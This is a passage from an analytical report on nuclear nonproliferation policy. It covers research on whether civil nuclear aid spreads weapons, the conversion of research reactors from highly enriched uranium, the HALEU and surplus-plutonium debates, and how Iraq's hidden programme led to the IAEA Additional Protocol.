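These sums are evidence of an inconsistent policy more than of proliferation. India, Israel and Pakistan already had the bomb, and their projects included fruit-fly control and nuclear medicine. The cases of Iran and Syria are more troubling:

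- Three projects in Iran supported the nuclear power plant at Bushehr. The State Department concluded that exporters following the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group would have refused to supply the same technology directly.
- The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations in September 2005, but the agency did not restrict Iranian projects until February 2007, after the UN Security Council had acted.
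- In 2006 the IAEA did refuse to help with a heavy-water reactor at Arak, which Iran said was for medical isotopes. The United States and other members saw it as a possible source of plutonium.
- In 2008 the board approved a feasibility study for a Syrian power plant while inspectors were still looking into claims that Syria had built a secret reactor. The United States went along after the agency promised to watch the project closely.

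GAO asked Congress to consider withholding the American share of aid to the four listed countries. The State Department strongly objected, arguing that nobody had shown that any project there had helped a weapons programme, and that withholding money from a common fund would not stop the projects. GAO replied that the department could not be fully confident of this when it had so little information. That is fair, but GAO was pointing to gaps in the record, not to an example of misuse.

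By 2011 the IAEA was sending out descriptions of proposals five weeks before the vote instead of two, and the State Department had written criteria for accepting foreign fellows. But an Energy Department official told Aloise's team that the descriptions still had too little detail to judge the risk reliably. The IAEA had not systematically tracked the later careers of former fellows. It had launched a system for keeping in touch with them, but the system depended on fellows choosing to report what they were doing.

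The IAEA's double role is easier to defend if aid persuades countries to accept stricter inspection, and some evidence suggests it does. Getmansky finds that governments whose policy preferences differ from Washington's are more likely to receive aid once they accept tougher IAEA inspections. Less reassuringly, they are also more likely to receive it when they sit on the agency's board. Her data cannot distinguish countries that the agency turned down from countries that never applied, so this is decent but not conclusive evidence of a bargain.

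### Studies that find a link

Technical aid for civil programmes could bring a country closer to nuclear weapons by supplying skills and equipment, creating a nuclear bureaucracy that lobbies for a bigger mission, and giving the government an innocent reason to buy technology that would otherwise look suspicious.

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civil nuclear cooperation. He found that countries with more agreements were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and to get them, and he concluded that "atoms for peace become atoms for war." This is the broadest claim in the literature because it covers even routine cooperation.

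An agreement may also lead to very little. Miller points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data, including Denmark, New Zealand and Uruguay, signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. A count of agreements may therefore partly measure how interested a government is in nuclear technology, or how many friends it has abroad, instead of what aid it received.

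Matthew Kroenig looked only at sensitive assistance, meaning enrichment or reprocessing technology or bomb designs, and found that countries that received it were more likely to acquire weapons. This is the least surprising result, since these transfers supply the hardest part of a weapons programme. French help let Israel build a secret reactor and reprocessing plant from the late 1950s, and in the early 1980s China gave Pakistan enough highly enriched uranium for a few bombs. Sensitive transfers once took place within open civil cooperation but now come almost entirely from illicit networks, so the finding has little bearing on today's IAEA projects.

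Brown and Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) is the study that bears most directly on the IAEA. They assembled the agency's technical cooperation projects since 1972 and tested whether countries that received them were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Countries that received projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to do so, and the effect was both statistically significant and large enough to matter. They suggest that some aid lowers the cost of a weapons programme, so more governments find one worth starting.

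It is hard to tell cause from effect in all three results. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign civil agreements and ask for fuel-cycle training, so the ambition may lead to the aid. Sweden designed its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly as groundwork for a weapon. France, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan all started building power reactors after their weapons work had begun.

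Another factor may also drive both technical aid and weapons programmes. Getmansky finds that fuel-cycle aid goes to relatively well-off IAEA members, while aid for farming and health goes more to poorer ones. Richer and more industrial countries are also better able to start a weapons programme, with or without the IAEA's help. Researchers can control for wealth and industry, and they can compare a country's position in one year with its weapons decisions in the next. But a government may prepare such a decision for a decade, and statistical controls can't account for a plan it has kept secret.

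### Countries with power reactors

Miller studied power reactors rather than agreements or training. He left out research reactors because he was interested in what happens when a country starts generating nuclear electricity, a question that Egypt, Turkey and Saudi Arabia now raise.

He counts 28 states that had a power reactor running or under construction between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued nuclear weapons. He treats a state as pursuing weapons only if it took a step such as a cabinet-level decision or work on equipment with no civil use. He compares these 28 with the 17 countries that pursued weapons after 1954. Ten of the 17 had a power programme at some point during the pursuit, but the power programme came first in only five (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan). Only Argentina had a reactor running beforehand.

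The count of 28 slightly overstates the support for the argument. Seven of the states inherited their reactors when the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia or Czechoslovakia broke up, and four never finished theirs, so only 17 built and ran a power reactor themselves. Some, such as West Germany and Japan, were also protected by a nuclear-armed ally and so had less need for their own weapons.

The more useful comparison is between a country's chances of starting a weapons programme with and without a power programme. Miller's data cover 1954 to 2000, and each observation is one country in one year. The last column is calculated from his percentages.

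| Situation | Country-years | Chance per year of starting a weapons programme | Implied number of starts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No power reactor running | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 |
| Power reactor running | 592 | 0.17% | 1 |
| None running or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 |
| Running or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 |

If only finished reactors count, countries with nuclear power look slightly safer. If reactors under construction count too, they look two and a half times as risky. (The four starts in the bottom row are one fewer than the five countries above, presumably because Miller compares each year's reactors with the following year's decisions.)

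The higher figure depends on how Iran and Argentina are classified. Iran's reactor project was dormant when its weapons work began, and historians dispute whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb. Moving Iran to the other group and excluding Argentina changes the rates to roughly 0.26 and 0.22 percent, a negligible difference.

Miller then ran nine statistical models with different definitions and controls. In seven of them, countries with power programmes had slightly lower odds of pursuing weapons, but the effect was not statistically significant at the usual level in any of the nine. In the model that used the broad definition and controlled for wealth and industrial capacity, countries with power programmes had 40 percent higher odds. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven in the same model.

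Miller concedes that the cases are few. Country-years with a power programme make up 12.6 percent of the total, so if power programmes made no difference, about two of the fifteen starts should fall there. Four did. Chance alone would produce four or more about 11 percent of the time, and it would take five to pass the usual 5 percent test. If power programmes doubled the risk, five or more starts would fall there only about 23 percent of the time, so a data set of this size would miss a doubling roughly three times out of four. Miller's evidence counts against the idea that power reactors are a main cause of proliferation, but it cannot rule out a moderate effect.

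The same is true of success in getting weapons. Of the countries that sought them after 1954, four of the nine with a power programme succeeded (44 percent), as did three of the eight without one (37.5 percent). Counting North Korea, a borderline case, as having a power programme changes the rates to 50 and 29 percent.

### Detection and dependence on imports

Miller thinks that power programmes give a weapons effort real technical help, but that foreign scrutiny and the threat of sanctions roughly offset it.

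He tested the point about scrutiny using 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were seeking weapons. The agencies underestimated progress in 15 percent of the assessments where the country had a power programme and in 52 percent where it did not. They overestimated progress in 48 percent of the assessments where the country had a power programme and in 15 percent where it did not.

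That leaves 37 and 33 percent of assessments correct, so American agencies were not much more accurate about countries with reactors. They were more suspicious of those countries and tended to overestimate their weapons efforts rather than underestimate them. Early suspicion still brings early pressure, which the argument depends on, but this is a weaker claim than better detection. The sample may also be skewed, since governments choose what to declassify and may withhold their worst misses.

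Sanctions followed the same pattern. Countries seeking weapons faced American nonproliferation sanctions in 29 percent of the years when they had a power programme and 9 percent of the years when they did not.

These sanctions can hurt because most power reactors depend on foreign fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power programmes but only 12 made fuel rods for light-water reactors. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands over their nuclear programme, most said that Taiwan had to accept, because nuclear plants would soon supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Canada threatened to withhold power reactors from South Korea if it built a reprocessing plant. Sweden's planners had meant the civil programme to help a military one, but buying American technology had the opposite effect. Swedish engineers came to prefer light-water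 reactors because they cost less to run, and these reactors needed American enriched uranium, which came with inspections.

Miller admits that these are easy cases for his argument. Taiwan, South Korea, Sweden and Japan were all allies or friends of the United States, and the first two also risked losing American military protection. The restraint failed where states had little to lose by defying Washington. France built its bomb before Washington had a firm policy against new nuclear powers. South Africa expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever it did about its bomb. The United States waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when it had other priorities.

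### Yugoslavia and the scientists who left

The political scientist Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, argues that aid can weaken a weapons effort from inside. He says most researchers wrongly assume that recipients absorb everything donors give. Much nuclear skill comes only from practice, and foreign experts may not pass it on. A badly run institute may also be unable to use what it receives. Above all, foreign training changes what scientists want and where they can go.

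He takes his framework from the economist Albert Hirschman, who wrote that people unhappy with an organisation can leave, complain or stay loyal. Foreign ties make leaving easier, because laboratories abroad already know the person's work, and complaining safer, because a scientist with friends abroad is harder to punish quietly. They also make it harder to stay loyal, because a physicist on a secret bomb project cannot publish, and colleagues in other countries may regard the work as shameful. Managers then begin to distrust their best people, which drives more of them away.

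His test case is Yugoslavia under President Tito, which he chose because it seems to support the critics of aid. The Soviet Union supplied a 6.5-megawatt research reactor at Vinča in Serbia, with no conditions on the fuel, and helped build a smaller one. The United States supplied a third reactor and $150,000 worth of equipment for a laboratory to extract plutonium. Norwegian engineers taught the Yugoslavs reprocessing, and in 1966 staff at Vinča separated their first small quantities of plutonium. In 1974 Tito ordered a weapons project, which made no real progress before it ended in 1987.

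Hymans argues that the programme had already lost much of its scientific talent by 1974. In the 1950s some of the most promising young physicists went to the West on fellowships and never came back. Dragoljub Jovanović, one of the country's two senior nuclear scientists, had fallen out with the other and advised his best students to leave while they were young. His son was among those who did. When Yugoslavia withdrew from CERN, the European physics laboratory, in 1961, it gave as one reason "the difficulties with Yugoslavs who do not want to return". Some who might have returned saw that colleagues with foreign training were not getting the leading jobs.

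Hymans blames the collapse primarily on bad management and says only that foreign aid sped it up. He expects this effect mainly in smaller developing countries with poorly run programmes, not in India or China, which have enough scientists to absorb the loss. He acknowledges a major counterexample in A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist who worked for a Dutch employer and returned to Pakistan with the knowledge for a centrifuge programme.

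The emigration is well documented, but its effect on the bomb project is harder to establish. Most of the 440 Yugoslav scientists who trained abroad in the 1950s returned. The aid also gave the country its reactors and reprocessing skills, and the programme was so badly run that it might have failed even if nobody had emigrated. Still, Yugoslavia shows that generous aid, even sensitive aid, is far from enough to produce a weapon. The case also shows a weakness in the data, since Miller lists Yugoslavia among the 28 states that never pursued weapons even though Tito had ordered a weapons project. Miller's source classes that work as only exploration.

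### Where the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers measuring different kinds of help.

| Researcher | Kind of help | Outcome | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fuhrmann | Bilateral civil agreements | Seeking and getting weapons | More likely |
| Kroenig | Enrichment, reprocessing, bomb designs | Getting weapons | More likely |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA fuel-cycle projects | Seeking weapons | More likely |
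| Miller | Power reactors | Seeking and getting weapons | No clear difference |
| Hymans | All open civil help to one country | Ability to build weapons | Weakened |

Brown and Kaplow can be right about fuel-cycle projects while Miller is right about reactors, because a country can run power stations on fuel it buys and can get fuel-cycle training without building a power station. Miller suggests that the restraints he describes are weaker for IAEA aid, since losing a few training courses matters much less to a government than losing its electricity.

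Researchers disagree over whether civil aid helps countries get the bomb. Philipp Bleek used models that estimate the chance that a country without the bomb will get it in a given year, and found no support for either Fuhrmann or Kroenig. Hymans reports that some of the models even linked civil aid to a significantly lower chance. Bleek did not believe this result and suspected that he had left out some other factor. Alexander Montgomery got a similar result but took it more seriously, arguing that many developing countries cannot make good use of the aid they receive.

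More statistical analysis of the same history will probably not settle this. Only seven countries have acquired nuclear weapons since 1954 by the coding Miller uses, so one or two doubtful cases can reverse a result. A study that starts in 1972 covers even fewer programmes, because France, China, Israel and India had already begun theirs.

Findings also depend on which outcome a study measures. Twenty-one countries have built fuel-cycle facilities without acquiring weapons, and fifteen of those had power programmes. A study that measures only whether countries sought or built a bomb counts nearly all of them as nonproliferation successes, though some could build one fairly quickly if they chose to. Miller acknowledges that this is "not a perfect outcome" but argues that a country without weapons cannot start a nuclear war.

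The evidence favours having the IAEA screen projects by subject over cutting off aid to whole countries. The evidence linking fuel-cycle projects to weapons is only suggestive, but giving members the full text of those few proposals months before the vote would add very little burden, and projects on crops and cancer could continue as before.

Miller's findings support exporting power reactors along with their fuel. He opposed insisting on the gold standard, and thought quiet diplomacy and the threat of sanctions could stop enrichment plants from spreading. But the leverage he describes depends on the buyer needing foreign fuel, and an enrichment plant would reduce that need.

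## Highly enriched uranium in civil reactors

Scholars of civil nuclear aid have studied whether governments used it to build weapons. Research reactors created a second danger, that someone could steal the fuel and make a weapon from it. In little more than a decade after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech, the nuclear powers exported research reactors to about forty countries, and many of those reactors came to run on highly enriched uranium. Governments have been trying to recover that uranium since the 1970s.

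Removing highly enriched uranium from a civil reactor can take decades. Venezuela's RV-1 reactor was built in the 1960s under Atoms for Peace, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026), and closed in the early 1990s. Nuclear News' *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (2026) reported that the reactor's last 13.5 kilograms of uranium left the country only in 2026, more than thirty years after it closed.

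### Why scientists wanted it

Research reactors are used to produce neutrons rather than electricity. Physicists pass neutron beams through materials to study their structure, engineers use neutrons to test reactor parts, and hospitals depend on isotopes made with them. Experiments are faster and more precise when more neutrons pass through each square centimetre, so the ideal core is small and intense. Uranium-238 makes such a core harder to achieve because it takes up space and absorbs neutrons. High enrichment removes most of it, which also lets a reactor run longer between refuellings.

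American officials knew from the start that exporting highly enriched uranium carried a proliferation risk. In 1955 they offered foreign buyers fuel enriched to about 20 percent, although research reactors in the United States typically used weapons-grade uranium. In 1958 the United States began exporting highly enriched fuel as well, mainly to improve reactor performance, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016). The Soviet Union capped its exports at 80 percent enrichment, which did little to reduce the risk.

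That study estimated the world's civil stock of highly enriched uranium at slightly more than 60 tons and military stocks at about twenty times as much. The smaller civil stock still poses a theft risk because a thief needs only one weak site, and civil sites are often less well protected than military ones. Many research reactors are small and short of money.

### How conversion works

In 1978 the United States started a programme to convert the reactors it had supplied to low-enriched fuel. The usual target is 19.75 percent, just under the legal threshold. Much lower enrichment would produce more plutonium, because the core would contain more uranium-238, which turns into plutonium. The National Academies compared two 40-megawatt reactors. The one fuelled with natural uranium makes about 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, which is one significant quantity. The one fuelled with weapons-grade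 uranium makes less than 100 grams, but it needs about 30 kilograms of fresh fuel a year, slightly more than one significant quantity of uranium-235. Taking both materials into account, fuel near 20 percent is the least attractive for making weapons.

The main engineering difficulty is fitting enough uranium into the fuel assemblies. Replacing uranium enriched to 93 percent with uranium enriched to 19.75 percent takes 4.7 times as much metal to supply the same uranium-235. The extra uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and operators often have to raise the reactor's power to compensate, which multiplies the amount needed by a further 1.2 to 2. Each kilogram of the old uranium is therefore replaced by 5.6 to 9.4 kilograms of the new. The new fuel has to fit into assemblies of the same size and shape, because the cooling channels and the experiments around the core were designed for them.

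Many medium-power reactors could do this with a dense uranium-silicon fuel that became available in the late 1980s. The most powerful reactors need a denser fuel, and the American programme chose foils of uranium alloyed with molybdenum. Earlier versions of molybdenum fuel failed irradiation tests in 2006, and the foils proved harder to manufacture than expected.

Conversion can also reduce the number of neutrons available to scientists. Hanson, Cheng and colleagues designed a low-enriched core for the reactor at the National Institute of Standards and Technology in Maryland. It would keep the same refuelling cycle but send fewer neutrons to the researchers' beams. The operators of reactors in Missouri and at Oak Ridge planned to make up for such losses by running at higher power.

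Participants in an international study agreed in 1980 that converting a reactor should cause no more than a marginal loss of performance or rise in operating costs. This principle won the operators' support. It also explains much of the delay, because operators could not convert high-performance reactors until someone invented a fuel that would barely harm their research.

### What the programme has achieved

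The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that runs the programme, has repeatedly put off the finish:

| Year of the estimate | Reactors to convert or close | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | 105 | 2014 |
| 2009 | 129 | 2018 |
| 2011 | 200 | 2020 |
| 2014 | 200 | 2035 |

The longer list explains some of the early delays, but the deadline was pushed back by fifteen years between 2011 and 2014 while the list stayed the same.

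The NNSA's count of reactors converted from highly enriched uranium or closed reached 111 when Kyoto University converted two experimental cores. Wilson, Bojanowski and colleagues (2024), engineers at Argonne National Laboratory, put completed conversions at just over 70. Closures also remove a risk, but the National Academies found that very few of them resulted from the effort to reduce highly enriched uranium. Most of the closed reactors were obsolete or too expensive to keep.

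A "converted" reactor may also still hold the old fuel, because the programme counts a conversion once the first low-enriched assembly goes in. The University of Michigan's reactor, the programme's first demonstration, counted as converted in 1981, and its used highly enriched fuel stayed on campus until October 1987. Kilograms are a better measure of security than reactors:

| Origin of the material | Removed by about the end of 2014 | Further removals then planned |
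| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1,264 kg of highly enriched uranium | 447 kg by 2019 |
| Russia | 2,121 kg of highly enriched uranium | 404 kg by 2020 |
| Other weapons-usable material | 1,825 kg of uranium and plutonium | 1,431 kg by 2022 |

That is more than five tonnes, a large gain for security by any standard. Several more tonnes fell outside the programme.

The remaining reactors are hard to convert. In 2016 the National Academies counted 74 civil research reactors that used highly enriched uranium, stored it or planned to use it. Many were in Russia, which had converted only one of its reactors before cooperation with Washington cooled. The United States had asked other countries to convert, but five powerful American reactors were still waiting for a new fuel in 2024.

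### Patients and medical isotopes

Doctors use technetium-99m in millions of scans a year, including scans for heart disease and cancer. It comes from molybdenum-99, which loses half its radioactivity every 66 hours, so nobody can stockpile it. For decades the main producers made molybdenum-99 by irradiating small targets of highly enriched uranium, and most of the uranium was left over.

In 1992 Congress restricted exports of highly enriched uranium for fuel and targets. A foreign buyer could receive it only if no suitable low-enriched substitute existed, the buyer promised to switch when one did, and the United States was developing one. Producers disliked the law, which gave them a reason to prepare for conversion. In 2005, after producers and some doctors warned that patients might lose access to medical scans, Congress exempted isotope makers in Canada, Belgium, France, Germany and the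 Netherlands. Critics said the exemption removed the main pressure to switch.

The supply then failed for an unrelated reason when a leak closed Canada's isotope reactor from May 2009 to August 2010, and hospitals ran short. The danger to patients had come from relying on a few old reactors, which the exemption did not address. A National Academies committee had meanwhile found no technical barrier to using low-enriched targets and expected the change to raise costs by less than 10 percent.

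The American Medical Isotopes Production Act of 2012 supported new American production of medical isotopes without highly enriched uranium. It also set exports of the uranium to end in January 2020, with a possible delay of up to six years if patients would otherwise face shortages. The Energy Department used that option in January 2020, when it certified that supply was still insufficient. NNSA (2020) limited the certification to two years. The department was also seeking a licence to send nearly 5 kilograms of the uranium to a Belgian producer, according to Exchange Monitor's *RadWaste Monitor Vol. 13 No. 3*.

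That April the government issued the last such licence, according to *United States secures HEU-free supply of Mo-99* (2021) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts. In December 2021 the energy and health secretaries certified that there was enough of the isotope from other sources, and the ban took effect on 2 January 2022.

Both patients and security eventually benefited. The 1992 law asked producers to switch once a substitute was ready, which gave them little reason to develop one quickly. The 2012 law added a deadline and funding. Producers in South Africa and Australia probably also helped by showing that low-enriched uranium targets worked.

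### Why security rules are weaker than safeguards

No international inspector could have ordered Venezuela to give up its uranium or hire more guards. Governments let the IAEA check their records of nuclear material because each wants assurance about its neighbours. They assume that every state will guard its own material out of self-interest, and they have good reason to keep the details of guards and alarms private. That assumption is weakest where the harm would fall elsewhere, since a government has to pay to protect a neglected university reactor, but a bomb made from its uranium might go off on another continent.

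The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material opened for signature in 1980 and dealt mostly with material in international transport. In 2005 its members agreed to extend it to material in domestic use and storage and to the sabotage of nuclear plants. The amendment needed ratification by two-thirds of the members and took effect only in May 2016. The United States, which had pushed for it, did not ratify it until 2015. Members must protect their material, make theft a crime and cooperate in recovering missing material, but they face no routine inspection. A government can invite IAEA experts to review its security and decides whether to publish their findings.

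In 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 went further on paper by obliging every state to have "appropriate effective" physical protection, but it did not define those words.

President Obama tried to make up for weak rules with political pressure. Leaders met at four Nuclear Security Summits, in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016, and each leader was expected to bring a concrete promise. This worked better for one-off actions, such as Ukraine's removal of its last highly enriched uranium just before the Seoul meeting, than for lasting commitments. At the final summit nearly two dozen countries promised to reduce civil use of the material and report their inventories, but only two have followed through, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024). Russia did not attend that summit, and no leaders' meeting has replaced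 the series.

Funding follows the same pattern, because the IAEA's security work depends mostly on donors, who can stop giving. The absence of a catastrophe makes this harder to fix because, as the National Academies committee observed, success against nuclear terrorism can make people think the threat has gone.

### Fuel between 5 and 20 percent

Conversion moved research reactors from highly enriched uranium to uranium enriched to just below 20 percent, on the understanding that it was unsuitable for weapons. Companies now want far larger amounts of the same material for power reactors. They call it high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which covers enrichment between 5 and 20 percent. HALEU allows smaller cores and longer running times, and most designers prefer an enrichment of 19.75 percent.

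Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Science* that the 20 percent enrichment threshold was never safe. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission concluded from studies at Los Alamos that uranium enriched below 10 percent was unusable in weapons in any quantity, but that uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent could be used if there was enough of it. The commission allowed exports up to 20 percent because the quantities would be small. Its later security rules dropped the quantity condition, for reasons that are still classified.

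Kemp and colleagues put the practical lower limit for a weapon at about 12 percent enrichment. They estimate that a weapon made from uranium enriched to 19.75 percent would need at least several hundred kilograms, far more than a typical research reactor uses. The American government is funding more than ten reactor concepts whose cores would hold from several hundred to many thousands of kilograms.

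"The Weapons Potential of High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium" calls for a new study by the weapons laboratories, with independent review because the Energy Department was itself paying for the fuel. In the meantime, it recommends either limiting power reactor fuel to 10 or 12 percent enrichment or protecting larger quantities of high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) as if they were weapons-grade. Guards must prevent the theft of weapons-grade uranium, whereas the current standard for HALEU aims only to detect a theft early.

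The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body of more than 10,000 members, called the proposal ill-considered. It said that research reactors had used HALEU for over sixty years with no evidence of attempted diversion, and that turning reactor fuel into a weapon would be very hard and for some fuels impossible. It objected to the United States changing an international threshold alone, and to a call for a study that already recommended what the study should conclude. It singled out the claim that countries with HALEU would be "only days away from a bomb" as inflammatory.

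The society is right about that phrase. Even for pure compounds of highly enriched uranium, the IAEA assumes one to three weeks. The sixty-year record is weaker evidence than it sounds, since it comes mostly from reactors that used small amounts, and Kemp and colleagues are worried about large amounts. The society also lists physical protection among the IAEA safeguards that have kept HALEU safe, but physical protection is each state's responsibility and not part of safeguards. Judging how hard a weapon would be to make depends on classified work that neither side could cite.

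Both sides wanted a government assessment. In January 2025 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, replied that the agency had regularly evaluated the risks, mostly in classified reports, and was "finalizing plans" for a National Academies study (NNSA (2025)). Hruby left office that month when the administration changed.

Since then, funding has advanced faster than regulation. In January 2026 the Energy Department awarded $900 million each to General Matter and American Centrifuge Operating to produce HALEU. GAO later found that the department had documented no analysis of whether its awards were enough. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Expand Uranium Enrichment* (2026), General Matter is already preparing its Kentucky site for HALEU, though it will not apply for permission to produce it until 2027. The United States is still writing rules for producing, transporting and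 using the fuel commercially. Trump's order on reforming the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked for lighter security requirements, while Kemp and colleagues want stricter ones.

The office that removes highly enriched uranium from the world's research reactors now also supports the commercial nuclear industry. In the NNSA newsletter *DNN Sentinel* (2026), the head of the nonproliferation branch writes that the branch uses its expertise "to accelerate the American commercial nuclear industry". In March 2026 the branch shipped 1.7 tonnes of high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) from a closed research facility in Japan, the largest international uranium shipment in the office's history. It will make the material available to reactor developers.

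Some of this helps security, because the branch advises companies while they are still designing their reactors, when changes are cheap. Drilling one hole for an IAEA camera in a finished plant can cost more than $100,000. But an office that supplies a fuel is poorly placed to judge how dangerous it is, a problem the Atomic Energy Commission also had.

### Surplus plutonium

HALEU is scarce, partly because Russia was the main supplier, and some developers would like to start with plutonium instead. The United States has nearly 20 tonnes of plutonium left over from its weapons programme. It had been diluting the material and burying it in New Mexico until President Trump ordered a halt in May 2025, except where the government has legal obligations to South Carolina. The Department of Energy (2026) chose five companies, including the reactor developer Oklo, and began negotiations with them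 on 27 May 2026. The 19.7 tonnes amounts to about 2,460 significant quantities of 8 kilograms each.

The department says this would turn a costly liability into an asset. Companies would pay for the processing plants and submit security plans. Oklo's chief executive, Jacob DeWitte, calls plutonium a "bridge fuel" until enrichment plants catch up. The plan may also improve security, because plutonium that has been through a reactor is mixed with highly radioactive waste and is much harder to steal.

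Three Democratic members of Congress wrote that the transfer would raise the risk of weapons spreading to rogue states or terrorists (Nilsen, 2026, *The Trump administration is working on a deal to give weapons-grade plutonium*). They also argued that the United States could hardly discourage other countries from using plutonium as fuel while doing so itself. That argument is somewhat weaker because the United States already supports a process towards civil reprocessing in South Korea.

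The theft risk is more immediate. Plutonium now under federal guard would have to travel to private plants, where workers would handle it in forms that are easier to lose track of than finished fuel. It might also stay there a long time. Mixed-oxide reactors can use plutonium as fuel, but the United States has none, according to Kovac (2026), in *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons*. In 2018, the government cancelled a half-built plant in South Carolina that was meant to make mixed-oxide fuel, after spending billions of dollars.

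In September 2026, environmental groups demanded the public review that they say federal law requires before any plutonium transfer (nuclear-news, *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway*, 2026). The department continued, and in November it offered up to $50 million to eight projects on fuels made from plutonium and similar elements.

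## Iraq's hidden programme and wider inspection

Governments let foreign inspectors check their accounts of nuclear material more readily than their guards and fences, but the rules they negotiated in the early 1970s set narrow limits on inspection. West Germany and Japan had the most to lose, because they were renouncing nuclear weapons while planning large nuclear industries. The NPT did not require the United States or Britain to accept inspection, so German and Japanese firms feared that inspectors would slow their plants and leak their designs while their American and British competitors faced neither problem. To reassure them, Washington and London offered to open their own civil plants to inspectors. Even so, West Germany did not ratify the treaty until 1975, and Japan not until 1976.

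### The standard agreement

The IAEA's standard agreement for NPT members dates from 1972, and the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints it. Under the agreement, inspectors must avoid "undue interference" in peaceful work, protect trade secrets and ask for only the minimum information they need. A state can insist that they read sensitive design documents on its premises, and it can ask for a separate accounting zone around a process step it wants to keep secret.

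The agreement still covered far more than earlier ones, which applied only to particular plants or shipments. It put the NPT's full coverage into practice, so the IAEA calls it a comprehensive safeguards agreement. In return, inspectors lost some access. Under the older rules they could visit a large fuel factory "at all times". Now their routine visits cover only "strategic points" agreed in advance, where they can measure or watch the material, and the agreement caps the number of days they spend there.

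The cap is 50 inspector-days a year for each power reactor. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, it is 30 × √E days a year, but never less than 450. E is the plant's stock or yearly flow, whichever is larger, in kilograms of plutonium (uranium counts for less, depending on its enrichment). A plant that handles 2,000 kg of plutonium a year can therefore receive up to about 1,340 inspector-days, and one that handles four times as much can receive up to only twice as many, about 2,680.

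### How material accounting works

The operator divides its plants into zones and records everything that enters or leaves each one. From time to time it also measures everything inside. The comparison gives the figure that inspectors care about:

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − measured closing stock

Inspectors audit the records and take their own measurements. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved anything.

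Accounting works well for the countable fuel assemblies at a reactor, but every measurement of loose material carries some error. Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the uncertainty in its yearly balance is 1 percent, or 80 kg. That equals ten significant quantities, so a gap of 30 kg could be a theft or just measurement error. For inspectors to catch a real loss 19 times out of 20 with only one false alarm in 20 years, the loss must be about 3.3 times the uncertainty, or roughly 260 kg. More frequent balances and good cameras reduce the problem, but accounting alone cannot solve it at a large plant.

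Accounting also cannot detect material that was never recorded. The standard agreement allows "special inspections" at other places if the state's information seems inadequate, but the agency must consult the state and obtain its agreement. If the state refuses, the dispute goes to the Board of Governors. Roberts writes that the agency has rarely used this power because member states see it as a threat to their sovereignty.

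### What inspectors found in Iraq

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted the standard agreement. Inspectors regularly checked the research reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear centre near Baghdad. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, they accounted for all the fuel.

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up any nuclear weapons work and let the IAEA look for it anywhere in the country. No safeguards agreement had ever given inspectors such rights. Iraq at first denied doing any such work. In June 1991, inspectors followed American intelligence to the gate of a military site, where they saw trucks leaving with heavy equipment. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when the inspectors tried to photograph it. Iraq admitted to an enrichment programme in July. In September, inspectors found documents on weapons work, and Iraqi forces held the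 inspectors in a car park for four days because they refused to hand the papers back.

Thousands of people had worked on the programme, which had pursued several enrichment methods at once. Its main plant was at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, but some of the work was done at Tuwaitha, in buildings close to the reactors that inspectors were visiting. Iraq had produced only a few grams of bomb-usable material by then. After the invasion, it had also begun a crash effort to recover highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel, but the war cut that effort short.

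Inspectors had correctly found no diversion of declared material, because the weapons programme did not need any until the crash effort. They had no right to enter the neighbouring buildings, and the usual terms required Iraq to report a new plant only shortly before nuclear material arrived there. Roberts counts Iraq among the cases in which the IAEA formally met its detection goals while a state broke the rules. Western intelligence agencies also missed most of the programme, although they had satellites and informants, which the inspectors did not.

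### What the Additional Protocol adds

The Board could fix some of this without a new treaty. In 1992 it asked states to report a new nuclear plant as soon as they decided to build it, and reaffirmed the agency's power to carry out special inspections. The agency tried to use that power in North Korea in 1993, but North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

Other changes needed new legal authority. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) describes five years of proposals, including some the agency dropped, such as verifying certain imports. A committee open to all members began negotiating the Model Additional Protocol in 1996, and the Board approved it in May 1997.

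| | Standard agreement | Additional Protocol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the state reports | Nuclear material and the plants that hold it | Also fuel-cycle research without nuclear material, every building on a nuclear site, makers of key equipment, uranium mines, exports of listed equipment and ten-year plans |
| Where inspectors can go | Routinely, only the agreed strategic points | Any place on a nuclear site, and other locations to check for undeclared work or settle a question |
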